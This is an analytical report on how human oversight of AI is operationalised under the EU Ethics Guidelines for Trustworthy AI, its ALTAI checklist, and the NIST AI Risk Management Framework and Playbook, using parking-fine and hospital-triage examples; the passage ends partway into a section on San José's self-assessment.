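# Putting Human Oversight into Practice under the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

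## What the two frameworks say about human oversight

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people monitor the system and can intervene in it, overrule it or stop it. It is a common safeguard where software helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Much of the vocabulary comes from two voluntary documents. An expert group wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI for the European Commission in 2019, and a US federal agency published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in 2023. An organisation that wants to follow either one has to operationalise it, which means turning a principle into a procedure that specifies who does what and when, and how to check whether it was done and whether it worked. How hard that is depends first on the wording, and both documents cover oversight only briefly.

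### Who wrote them, and for whom

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a 52-member body that advised the European Commission, wrote the EU guidelines. The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines are meant for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, and for the people AI affects. The first of their seven requirements is "human agency and oversight". They also include assessment questions, which the group reworked after a pilot into a self-assessment checklist, ALTAI, in July 2020.

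In a commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, one member of the group called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", though also the best text in the world on the subject. More fundamentally, the member argued that "trustworthy AI" makes no sense as a concept, because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. This objection has some force for oversight in particular, because if only people can be trustworthy, it matters a good deal who oversees the system, and the group did not specify who should.

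The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards, wrote the American text. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to prepare a resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview. NIST intended the framework for any sector and any use, and wanted it to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, privacy and explainability, but human oversight is not one of them. NIST put its requests about oversight in scattered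 entries across four tables of outcomes and in a two-page appendix.

### The EU paragraph, clause by clause

The EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI cover oversight in a single paragraph under the requirement *Human Agency and Oversight*. Just before it, they cite people's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The oversight paragraph begins by stating that oversight helps ensure that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy or cause other adverse effects. These aims are separate, because a reviewer may catch many wrong decisions without giving the person concerned any more say.

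The group added that oversight "may be achieved through governance mechanisms such as" three approaches, joined by "or", so an organisation can pick one, combine them or do something else. To see how the three differ, suppose a city uses cameras and software to read number plates and issue parking fines.

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) is the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". In the city, an officer could step in before each fine goes out. The group required only that the officer be able to look at every fine, not that they actually do so. Later explanations are often stricter. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), says that under HITL the AI suggests an action and a person validates or corrects it before it takes place. An office whose staff can open any case but seldom do so would meet the 2019 definition but not the Spanish one.

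The group added that HITL is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It gave no examples, but a bank has only a fraction of a second to screen each card payment for fraud, and nobody would want a spam filter that held every message until a person had read it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, raises another difficulty in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It cites a warning from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that systems mixing people and software can combine the faults of both. People slow the software down and bring in their own biases, while the software's pace and rigidity hinder human judgment.

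Human-on-the-loop (HOTL) is the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system, together with monitoring of its operation. The definition combines two activities that have little in common. Design happens before the system issues any fines, probably at a supplier, where engineers set the confidence level a number plate reading must reach before the software acts on it. Monitoring happens afterwards and is done by city staff, who see daily totals and complaints. Because the two activities involve different people with different knowledge, a record that the engineers did their part does not show that city staff monitored the system.

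Read strictly, the HOTL definition gives people the power to intervene only during design, and mentions only monitoring during operation. The group probably meant more, since "on the loop" commonly refers to a supervisor who watches and steps in when necessary. But an organisation that copied the definition into its own policy could end up with an employee who watches a dashboard and has no authority to act on it.

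Human-in-command (HIC) is the capability to oversee the overall activity of the system, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The group said this can include deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, setting how much discretion staff keep, or ensuring that someone can override a decision the system has made. In the city, HIC belongs to the council or a senior official, who might switch the cameras off around a hospital. Of the three definitions, only this one mentions overriding a decision, which is slightly surprising because the officer who handles a fine is best placed to override it.

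The group also wrote that public enforcers must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate, and that the amount of oversight can vary with the application area and the potential risk. It added that, all other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be.

The compensation rule is the most useful sentence in the paragraph for anyone writing a procedure, because it gives an organisation an alternative when HITL is not feasible. However, the group did not specify how much testing compensates for a given reduction in oversight, so the city cannot work out how many test images make up for one absent officer. Testing is also an imperfect substitute for oversight. Testers check the conditions they thought of, and a large part of the case for having a person present is that other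 conditions will arise. The EDPS gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. Such unusual light and obstacles were rare in the system's training data.

The group also did not specify who should oversee, what training or seniority that person needs, how long they should have for each case, or how many errors they should catch. An officer counts as HITL whether they have four seconds or ten minutes for each fine. Researchers at SE-ML, a project on software engineering for machine learning, found that the guidelines as a whole do not specify actions for the people who build AI systems, so they compiled 14 practices from the academic and professional literature.

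### Why the presence of a person is not enough

The question of time and standards matters more because people often fail to notice a machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a driver might follow the satnav into a road marked as closed, despite being able to see the sign and having full control of the car.

Experts are prone to automation bias as well. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This is good evidence, because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. The EDPS's example from policing is weaker. Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects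 by their risk of reoffending, and officers, who kept the final decision, frequently followed its scores. This may be a sign of automation bias, but officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right.

The EDPS adds that an overseer may notice an error and still let it pass, either because they fear the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right or because they feel less qualified than the software. It therefore distinguishes formal involvement from oversight that is "meaningful", which improves the quality of decisions, and "effective", which has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to presume that the decisions are automated and to design its safeguards accordingly.

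Automation bias also exposes a problem with the compensation rule, which depends on how much oversight a person "can exercise". If an organisation may judge this by its formal arrangements, a tired officer who approves everything counts as strong oversight, and the city may test its software less. The EDPS's presumption, which goes further than the expert group did, would close that loophole by requiring the organisation to treat the officer as absent and test more.

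### The NIST outcomes

NIST instead described what an organisation should have in place, grouping these outcomes under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture; Map covers the setting in which a system will work; Measure covers the testing and tracking of its risks; and Manage covers the response to those risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists all the categories and numbered subcategories within each function. Nine subcategories bear most directly on oversight.

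One outcome under NIST's Govern function, GOVERN 2.1, is that roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for handling AI risks are documented and clear to everyone in the organisation. GOVERN 2.3 makes the executive leadership responsible for decisions about those risks. GOVERN 3.2, which is closest to the overseer's own job, calls for policies and procedures "to define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight". A human-AI configuration is NIST's term for how people and an AI system divide tasks and decisions. To satisfy GOVERN 3.2, the city with the parking cameras would document whether the software issues fines alone, passes doubtful plates to an officer or only advises. It would also separate the officer's role from that of whoever checks the system as a whole.

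NIST uses the word "oversight" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In an appendix on the people involved with AI, it assigns "governance and oversight" tasks to management, senior leaders and the board of directors, who hold legal authority over the organisation. It lists the people who run a system day to day and assess its output separately, under "operation and monitoring". A company could therefore point to a board committee as its oversight while nobody reviews individual outputs.

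MAP 3.5, in the Map function, is the only subcategory that contains the exact phrase "human oversight". Under it, processes for human oversight "are defined, assessed, and documented in accordance with organizational policies". "Assessed" is the most demanding of these terms because it implies that someone examines whether the process is any good. But the organisation assesses the process against its own policy. A city whose policy allowed officers four seconds for each fine could therefore record a success if they took four seconds.

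Two neighbouring outcomes support oversight. Under MAP 2.2, an organisation should document the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them make decisions. For the parking officer, that might be a note that the software misreads dirty plates. Under MAP 3.4, the organisation should have processes to define, assess and document operators' proficiency with the system's performance and trustworthiness. It can test this fairly directly by giving officers a set of plates with known errors, although NIST set no pass mark.

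The remaining outcomes apply once a system is running. In MEASURE 3.3, NIST says that users and affected communities should have a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and that the organisation should build this feedback into the metrics it uses to evaluate the system. A motorist's appeal against a fine thus provides evidence about the software. The EU group covered redress under its accountability requirement and did not tie it to the overseer's work.

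MANAGE 2.4 is the firmest of the nine. An organisation should have mechanisms "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and people who understand that they are responsible for doing so. The mechanisms should be "in place and applied", so an off switch that nobody has ever been allowed to use would fall short. To make the trigger usable, the city would have to state the intended use precisely and decide how many wrong fines count as an inconsistency. MANAGE 2.4 deals with whole systems. Overriding a single output comes under MANAGE 4.1, which includes it with appeal, incident response and decommissioning among the items that a plan for monitoring after deployment should cover.

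None of the Measure subcategories explicitly calls for measuring the overseer's performance. NIST's introduction to the function mentions metrics for human-AI configurations, and MEASURE 1.2 calls for regular assessment of whether existing controls are effective. An organisation that regards its reviewers as a control could take MEASURE 1.2 as a reason to test them, but it would have to make that connection itself.

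NIST says the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose among the categories according to their resources. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and it lets each organisation set its own level where law, regulation or sector guidelines have not. Two hospitals using the same diagnostic software could therefore choose different tolerances and give their doctors very different amounts of time to check it, and both would be following the framework.

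NIST can reasonably defend leaving out a single rule on review times, because one rule would not suit both medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and NIST has no power to enforce it. But without such specifics, a statement such as "we follow the AI RMF" is little evidence of how well anybody watches the system.

### The problems that NIST left open

In Appendix C of its framework, on human-AI interaction, NIST lists four issues that "merit further consideration and research".

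The first is the definition of roles. Configurations range from fully autonomous to fully manual, and a system may decide alone, defer to a human expert or provide an additional opinion. NIST says some systems may need no human oversight, such as a model that improves video compression, but it gives no test for identifying them. The option of deferring to an expert assumes that a system will hand over a case when it is uncertain. The EDPS disputes this, because a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed unless its designers have built in an explicit way to hand the case over.

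NIST next addresses bias. People bring their own biases into design, deployment and use, and an opaque system can make the effects worse. NIST also observes that the results of human-AI interaction vary. In some conditions, such as judgments that depend on perception, the AI can amplify human biases and make the joint decision more biased than one made by either the person or the AI alone. In other conditions, the two complement each other and perform better together. An organisation therefore cannot assume that adding a reviewer improves decisions, and has to check whether it does for the task at hand. Finally, NIST notes that people interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their preferences and skills.

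At the end of the appendix, NIST wrote that the degree to which people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output" requires further study. It added that data on how often, and why, people overrule AI systems in actual use "may be useful to collect and analyze". Without such data, an organisation can hardly tell whether its human oversight works, yet NIST only suggested collecting it and did not make this an outcome in the Core. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short chapter of the framework, NIST also left the evaluation of whether the framework itself works to future activities, and encouraged users to make their own periodic checks in the meantime.

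### The two texts side by side

| | EU guidelines (2019) | NIST AI RMF 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Object of oversight | Single decisions (HITL), design and operation (HOTL), or the overall use of the system (HIC) | The human-AI configuration, the system in operation, and the organisation's own oversight processes |
| Trigger | Application area and potential risk; less oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance | The organisation's own policies and risk tolerance; some systems may need no oversight |
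| Named roles | None inside the organisation; public enforcers outside it | Executive leadership; the organisation defines the rest |
| Power to stop | Under HIC: a decision not to use the system, or the ability to override it | MANAGE 2.4: supersede, disengage or deactivate; MANAGE 4.1: appeal and override |
| Evidence required | None in the oversight paragraph | Documents on roles, processes and proficiency; override data only "may be useful" |

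The EU guidelines are better on the forms oversight can take, and their compensation rule has no close counterpart in the NIST framework. The NIST framework is better on the organisation around the overseer: who answers for the risk, who can switch the system off, and what records to keep. An organisation could sensibly use the EU terms to choose a form of oversight and the NIST outcomes to staff and document it. It would still have to decide how much time overseers get and how many errors they should catch. Lawmakers have since taken up part of the task, notably in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

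### Where the NIST text stands now

NIST is rewriting its framework. It had planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 led to earlier changes. According to the notice above the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the plan instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. By early December 2026, no public draft had appeared.

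In the meantime, NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for a version of the framework adapted to critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In August, it asked for comments on a draft evaluation method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

Readers of recent US documents will also see AI called "Super Intelligence" (SI), because President Donald Trump signed an order in September 2026 making that the preferred federal term, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The technology is the same, although "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

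The revision could affect oversight because of where the framework places GOVERN 3.2, which covers the roles of people who work with and oversee AI systems. It belongs to a category whose heading concerns workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Its own wording mentions none of these, so NIST could keep it intact under another heading. But the category will have to change if NIST carries out the instruction, and organisations that cite GOVERN 3.2 by number in their policies may have to look for it elsewhere.

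## The EU assessment list: turning the guidelines into questions

The EU expert group itself tried to put the oversight paragraph into practice, first in the pilot questions at the end of the 2019 guidelines and then in the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The list is voluntary and had no certification scheme when it was published, as noted in Inside Global Tech (2020), a blog by the law firm Covington.

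### The questions of 2019 and 2020

The table gives the questions on human oversight in substance.

| Subject | Pilot list (2019) | ALTAI (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of oversight | Did you consider the appropriate level of human control, and can you describe it? | Is the system self-learning or autonomous, or does a person oversee it in the loop, on the loop or in command? |
| The overseer | Who is the "human in control", and at what moments and with what tools can they intervene? | Have the overseers had specific training in how to exercise oversight? |
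| Audit | Did you take measures to enable audit and to remedy problems with the system's autonomy? | No question under oversight; auditability comes under accountability |
| Detection and response | Which mechanisms did you establish to assess whether something could go wrong? | Did you establish any mechanisms for adverse effects on the user or the person concerned? |
| Stopping | Is there a stop button or procedure, and does it abort the whole process, abort part of it or hand control to a person? | Is there a stop button or procedure to abort an operation safely when needed? |
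| Self-learning or autonomous systems | Did you put more specific control mechanisms in place? | Did you take specific oversight measures to reflect the system's nature? |

ALTAI improved on the pilot list in two ways. It added the question about training, and it applied the questions about detection and stopping to every organisation, whereas the pilot list had limited them to self-learning or autonomous systems. The wider scope matters because much of the software that ranks patients or job applicants is neither self-learning nor autonomous.

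However, the group also dropped probably the most useful question in the pilot list, which required an organisation to name the "human in control" and the moments when that person can step in. An organisation trying to answer it may discover that nobody fits the description. In ALTAI, the organisation only has to choose a category, and the HITL category requires only the ability to intervene.

The question about detection also became easier to answer. In 2019 the group asked which mechanisms an organisation had established, so a respondent had to list them. In 2020 it asked whether the organisation had established any, so a respondent with only a complaints mailbox could answer yes.

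### What the pilot found

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and more than 350 stakeholders took part. The group collected feedback through an online survey, in-depth interviews and open contributions to the European AI Alliance, a forum set up by the Commission. According to DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, the group held fifty interviews with selected companies and used separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical stakeholders.

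According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's website for the online tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the feedback showed that the list needed work in four respects: how practical it was to complete, what it covered, how it was organised, and how it fitted with current rules and good practice. In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and separated legal obligations from recommendations more clearly. It also decided to limit the use of adjectives that are open to interpretation.

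The decision about adjectives may explain why the question about the "appropriate level of human control" disappeared. The reasoning is sound, because a hospital and its software supplier could disagree completely about what is appropriate and still both answer yes. But instead of removing the question, the group could have asked organisations to write down the level they considered appropriate and why, which would have given an auditor something to check. The list also kept some vague terms, such as "specific" training and a stop procedure that works "when needed".

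The pilot was a consultation about the questions, so it gave the group good evidence about whether organisations could understand and complete the list, but little about whether completing it improved oversight.

### Who answers the questions

The 2019 guidelines include a table that divides assessment work within an organisation. Management and the board discuss the development, purchase and use of AI systems, and staff bring critical concerns to them. The compliance or legal department monitors how the organisation uses the list and keeps internal policies up to date. Product developers apply the list and log the results, and quality assurance checks those results and escalates unsatisfactory ones. Human resources handles skills and training, and procurement adds a check for trustworthy AI to the purchasing process. Developers and project managers use the list day to day and document the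 outcome.

This table is the closest the expert group came to specifying who does what. It would suit a company that builds its own software, but it has no row for the overseer. A hospital that bought a system could assign every task in the table without consulting the nurses who would have to check the output.

The group recommended that a multidisciplinary team complete ALTAI. *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist* (Wahl, 2020) lists possible members, including front-end staff who will use the system, developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers and managers. Involving front-end staff is an improvement because they know how much time they have for each case. However, their involvement is only a suggestion, and a manager can still complete the list alone.

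### A hospital fills in the list

Suppose a hospital buys software for its emergency department. The software reads each new patient's symptoms and vital signs and proposes a priority from one to five, which a triage nurse confirms or changes. On a busy evening, the nurse has about forty seconds for each patient. To give a patient a higher priority than the software proposed, the nurse must write a justification and get consent from a doctor, who is usually with someone else. The hospital also rates its nurses on how many patients they process per hour.

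A manager could truthfully give a satisfactory answer to every oversight question in ALTAI. The nurse can intervene in every case, so the system counts as HITL. All the nurses have attended the supplier's course, staff can report problems on an incident form, and the IT department can switch the software off. The supplier retrains the software every year and notifies the hospital, which the manager counts as a measure for a self-learning system. The pilot list would have been only slightly better. The manager would have named the triage nurse as the "human in control" and said that the nurse can intervene just before the patient joins the queue.

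The nurse still lacks the time to judge the proposal and the authority to change it. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study of AI safety in health care, one participant distinguished between "how to use a device" and "how to supervise a system". The supplier's course may well cover only use. Other participants said that clinicians need organisational arrangements that let them challenge and override the output. None of ALTAI's five oversight questions covers such arrangements.

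The hospital can fail a question only if the question refers to a particular person, a quantity and a record that somebody else can inspect. The figures in the next table are illustrations. The hospital would have to choose its own before looking at the results.

| ALTAI question | The hospital's truthful answer | A version the hospital could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Form of oversight | A nurse confirms every priority. | Last month, did the nurse have at least two minutes for 95% of patients, and could they raise a priority without anyone's consent? |
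| Training | All nurses attended the supplier's course. | In the past six months, did every nurse assess 20 old cases, correct at least four of the five that the software had got wrong, and leave at least 13 of the other 15 unchanged? |
| Detection and response | Staff can file an incident form. | Did a named doctor review, within seven days, every patient who deteriorated in the waiting room, and record whether the software had ranked them too low? |
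| Stop procedure | The IT department can switch the software off. | In the last drill, did the nurse in charge switch it off without asking a manager, and did manual triage begin within five minutes? |
| Self-learning or autonomous systems | The supplier sends a notice after retraining. | Before the last update went live, did the hospital rerun its test cases, and did a named person have the power to refuse the update? |

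The training question includes cases the software got right, because otherwise a nurse who changed every priority would pass. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends including "known-wrong cases" in overseers' training. It adds that where an organisation measures throughput, overriding the system should not harm an overseer's career. ALTAI's oversight questions don't cover this, so the hospital would need a sixth question: did any nurse receive a lower rating last year because they took time to check or change priorities?

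The EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers enough time for review and not misuse human oversight to shift the blame onto them when a system fails. If a patient came to harm in this hospital, the records would show that a nurse had confirmed the priority, but not that the nurse had forty seconds to do it.

Questions of this kind take a lot of work to answer. Someone has to assemble cases with known answers, which is difficult in triage because experienced clinicians sometimes disagree about the right priority. Nurses may also be more careful in a test than at the end of a night shift, so good test results would be encouraging but not conclusive. The rewritten questions fall somewhere in the middle of the continuum described in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), which runs from simple checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight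 is effective in a specific context.

### What happened when people used ALTAI

Several research teams have applied the list to real systems. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) reports the most encouraging results. It assesses SMIRK, a prototype that detects pedestrians with a radar and a camera and brakes the car automatically. Two researchers drafted the answers, two others revised them with ethical questions in mind, and four industry engineers reviewed the result.

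The researchers classified SMIRK as HOTL because it brakes without the driver's approval. Since it also has no procedure for aborting a decision in the moment, they concluded that training the developers in oversight was crucial. They considered the driver under a separate question about over-reliance and suggested a dashboard light that shows when SMIRK is ready to intervene.

The question about detection and response was the most productive, giving findings specific enough for an engineer to act on. Borg and colleagues found that SMIRK could detect that it had missed a pedestrian from the driver's own braking or from a collision. It could detect needless braking only if the driver could report it, for example with a feedback button. They also noted that the first two planned versions, which had no network connection, would have no such features. But the researchers were developing SMIRK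 themselves, and the company in their case study was fictional, so they had good reason to answer carefully and no customers to reassure.

The results were less favourable when a team assessed a product that someone else had built. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, September 2026) examined a product recommender on a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods. The three researchers first practised on the section on human agency and oversight and discussed their difficulties. Each then completed the whole list independently, and two platform employees completed it together.

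The tool scores each requirement, and the four assessments differed widely, with transparency scores ranging from zero to about four. The platform had bought the recommender off the shelf, so even its senior staff could not answer some questions about how it worked. The tool had no "don't know" option, which forced the researchers to guess. It also recommended a stop button, which they found hard to interpret for a shopping website. The platform told the researchers that the exercise had been "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender.

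Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of missing information, ambiguous questions and differing values. Their study also covered only one, fairly low-stakes system, so it provides little evidence of how ALTAI would perform in a hospital. It is still a warning for anyone who buys AI systems, because buyers often lack the same information.

Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, studied three health projects for older people, including a tool that tracks patients' movements during physical rehabilitation at home. Each project's leader completed the online ALTAI tool, and the researchers then held a workshop with each team. Participants found ALTAI easy to use but its recommendations extensive, repetitive and hard to apply, so the researchers wrote a simpler list. Its advice on oversight includes providing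 training, but does not specify what overseers should learn or how to check that they have learned it.

Rajamäki and colleagues also found that the tool's developers had not published how each answer affects the scores. It is also unclear whether a high score is good or bad. Rajamäki and colleagues reported that high scores come with many recommendations, which suggests that high scores indicate problems. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) treats high scores as good results. The system it describes scored lower on human agency and oversight than on most other requirements, yet the tool recommended no improvements there. A manager with the same result would not know whether oversight needed improvement or what to change.

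Reviewers of the list have raised similar concerns. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) examined its strengths and weaknesses in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*. According to *E-LENS* (2025), they criticised ALTAI for lacking actionable recommendations for industry and guidance suited to an organisation's progress in AI ethics. AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach* states that small companies, and even big ones, often find the list hard to put into practice, and offers a method for adapting it to a particular sector, with examples from similar uses. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, warns that yes or no answers to ALTAI's 63 questions are not enough and says that developers should justify the safeguards they chose.

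None of the three trials tested whether overseers caught more errors after their organisation had completed the list. The evidence therefore supports using ALTAI to start a discussion, especially among people who know the system well, but not using its scores to compare systems or to judge how well people oversee them.

### Is it fair to expect more of a checklist?

The High-Level Expert Group on AI could reply that it never intended ALTAI as a test. In the 2019 guidelines, it said that compliance with the pilot list was not evidence of legal compliance. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the instructions for the online tool, it declines to guarantee that a system assessed with the tool meets the seven requirements. DataEthics.eu says the questions aim to encourage "thoughtful reflection". On this view, the hospital manager who answered yes to everything misused the list, and the disagreement among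 the four Norwegian assessments was useful because it showed what people did not know. Tokas and colleagues largely agree, and recommend ALTAI for structured discussion rather than for scoring.

In May 2026, the EDPS published a checklist to help the EU's own institutions reflect on human oversight. It likewise stated that the checklist was not a formal compliance assessment tool (EDPS, 2026).

This defence is convincing when an organisation completes the list for its own benefit. It is weaker when others rely on the answers, which seems likely to happen. Borg and colleagues expected assessments like ALTAI to become a condition of doing business with carmakers. Rajamäki and colleagues thought ALTAI could become standard for AI projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. A supplier that wants a contract has an incentive to answer yes, and a buyer who sees only the answers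 cannot tell whether the supplier answered carefully.

One solution is to require evidence with each answer. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy* (2026) proposes ALTAI as a "procedural anchor" for AI in clinical settings, and *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) matches the list's requirements with items an organisation could produce. For oversight, these include controls for overruling the system, escalation policies and training materials. Such items are better than a bare yes, but the hospital in the example could produce all of them too. A buyer or inspector would learn much more from a log of how long nurses spent on each patient, how often they changed a priority and what happened to those patients.

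## The NIST Playbook and how organisations have used it

The Playbook is NIST's nearest counterpart to ALTAI, and any working procedure for human oversight in the AI RMF should be there. For each subcategory, it gives a short explanation, suggested actions, questions whose answers an organisation can document, and references. NIST lets users adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework, so the current entries still follow the 2023 text.

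### From outcomes to evidence

NIST suggests eight actions under GOVERN 3.2, which covers roles for human-AI configurations and oversight. Two of them do little more than repeat the outcome, since they tell the organisation to establish policies that define people's roles. Others are more specific. In the hospital with the triage software, where a nurse has about forty seconds to confirm or change each proposed priority, they would mean setting proficiency standards for the people who operate the system and for those who oversee it. The hospital should also have a procedure for tracking risk information about human-AI configurations and their outcomes. A log of every priority that a nurse changed, and of what then happened to the patient, would satisfy this last suggestion, which goes further than NIST's Appendix C.

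NIST also recommends distinguishing overseers from the people who use the system. This is sensible, but a hospital could apply it badly if the triage nurse uses the software and is also the only person who checks each proposal. If the hospital recorded the nurse as a user and a quality manager as the overseer, both labels would be reasonable, but nobody would have a duty to check individual priorities. The hospital would need to write down that the nurse checks each patient's priority and the manager checks how well the nurses do so.

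For GOVERN 3.2, NIST asks how far the organisation has documented the "appropriate level of human involvement". The EU group dropped a very similar phrase from its own list. NIST's version is somewhat better because it calls for a written description, which an auditor could dispute. NIST also asks how the organisation assesses whether staff have the necessary skills, training and resources. Time is a resource, so the hospital would have to mention the forty seconds to answer honestly.

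The Playbook's best advice is in its entry for MAP 3.5, the subcategory on processes for human oversight. According to myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5*, which reproduces the entry, NIST considers it vital in high-stakes settings to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight procedures before deployment. The suggested actions include testing under conditions similar to deployment, involving the relevant staff, and evaluating oversight practices for "validity and reliability", which the entry does not define. In the usual sense of these terms, the hospital's procedure would be valid if nurses who followed it corrected the software's mistakes, and reliable if different nurses reached similar decisions about the same patient. The hospital could check both by giving several nurses the same past cases, some with known errors, at the pace of a normal evening.

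The entry has two weaknesses. NIST suggests a retest when the oversight practices change extensively, but does not mention changes to the software. If the supplier retrained the system and it began to make new kinds of mistakes, the hospital could follow the suggestion and still rely on an old test. The four documentation questions are also less demanding than the actions. They cover roles, the assessment of staff skills, training and the testing of the AI system, but not the results of a test of the overseers. An organisation that worked from the questions could therefore answer them all fully without having tested its overseers.

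For MANAGE 2.4, on switching systems off, NIST's *Manage* page gives examples of when an organisation may need to act, including when a risk exceeds its tolerance or when it cannot reduce an impending risk in time. Several of the suggested actions are specific: reviewing plans for backup systems, preserving evidence, analysing the root cause of each deactivation and setting criteria for putting the system back into use. Another reads "Regularly review Identify system incident thresholds", which seems to be an editing error and leaves it unclear whether an organisation should set thresholds or only review them.

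Most of this advice covers what to do after someone has decided to act. The outcome itself calls for assigned responsibilities, but none of the suggested actions is to name the person who may deactivate the system or to practise deactivating it. NIST addresses this authority most directly in a different entry, GOVERN 1.7 on decommissioning, which asks who will receive a concern about the AI and whether they have authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. None of the suggested actions for MANAGE 4.1 mentions overriding a single output.

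The table shows what the hospital could file if it took the suggestions seriously, and how the arrangement could still fail.

| Outcome | Most specific suggestions | Evidence the hospital could file | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2 | Set proficiency standards for overseers; track outcomes of the human-AI configuration | Job descriptions for the nurse and the quality manager; a log of changed priorities and patient outcomes | The hospital writes the job descriptions and never starts the log |
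| MAP 3.5 | Evaluate oversight practices; test in conditions like those of deployment | Nurses' results on old cases with known errors, at normal speed | The supplier retrains the software and nobody repeats the test |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Review thresholds for deactivation and plans for a backup | The threshold, the name of the person on each shift who may switch the software off, and the date of the last drill | The named person first has to ask a manager |

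The Playbook therefore contains the material for a procedure, including a test of the overseers. But the organisation has to pick that material out from other suggestions that it could satisfy with a policy document.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

In July 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a companion to the framework for systems that generate text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including human-AI configuration. The framework uses this term neutrally to describe how people and a system divide tasks. The Profile, as quoted in *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), uses it for arrangements or interactions that can lead to automation bias, overreliance, "algorithmic aversion", inappropriate anthropomorphising or emotional entanglement. An organisation that uses both documents should specify which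 sense it means, because "we have documented our human-AI configurations" could refer to a staffing plan or a list of dangers.

Algorithmic aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's output even when it is good, is a useful addition because it leads overseers to reject correct outputs. An organisation that measures only how often staff override the system cannot tell whether a high rate reflects careful checking or distrust.

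The Profile's own suggested actions under GOVERN 3.2 include defining acceptable use policies for generative AI, which should cover the kinds of request an application should refuse. tagcai, in *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, recommends that such a policy identify approved tasks, required reviews and the events that trigger escalation. It also recommends a map of roles that shows who owns the system at each stage, what evidence they need at each handover and who has authority when something serious goes wrong. Following this advice would help a hospital that wanted to use a chatbot to draft discharge letters, since the doctors would know which letters they had to read, but it would not show how many errors they noticed.

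### San José grades itself

In 2023, the City of San José in California, which has about 970,000 residents, compared its AI governance with the AI RMF. By then, an official in the IT department was responsible for AI governance, and the City reviewed every technology purchase, carried out impact assessments for medium- and high-risk proposals, and kept a public register of algorithms that affect residents.

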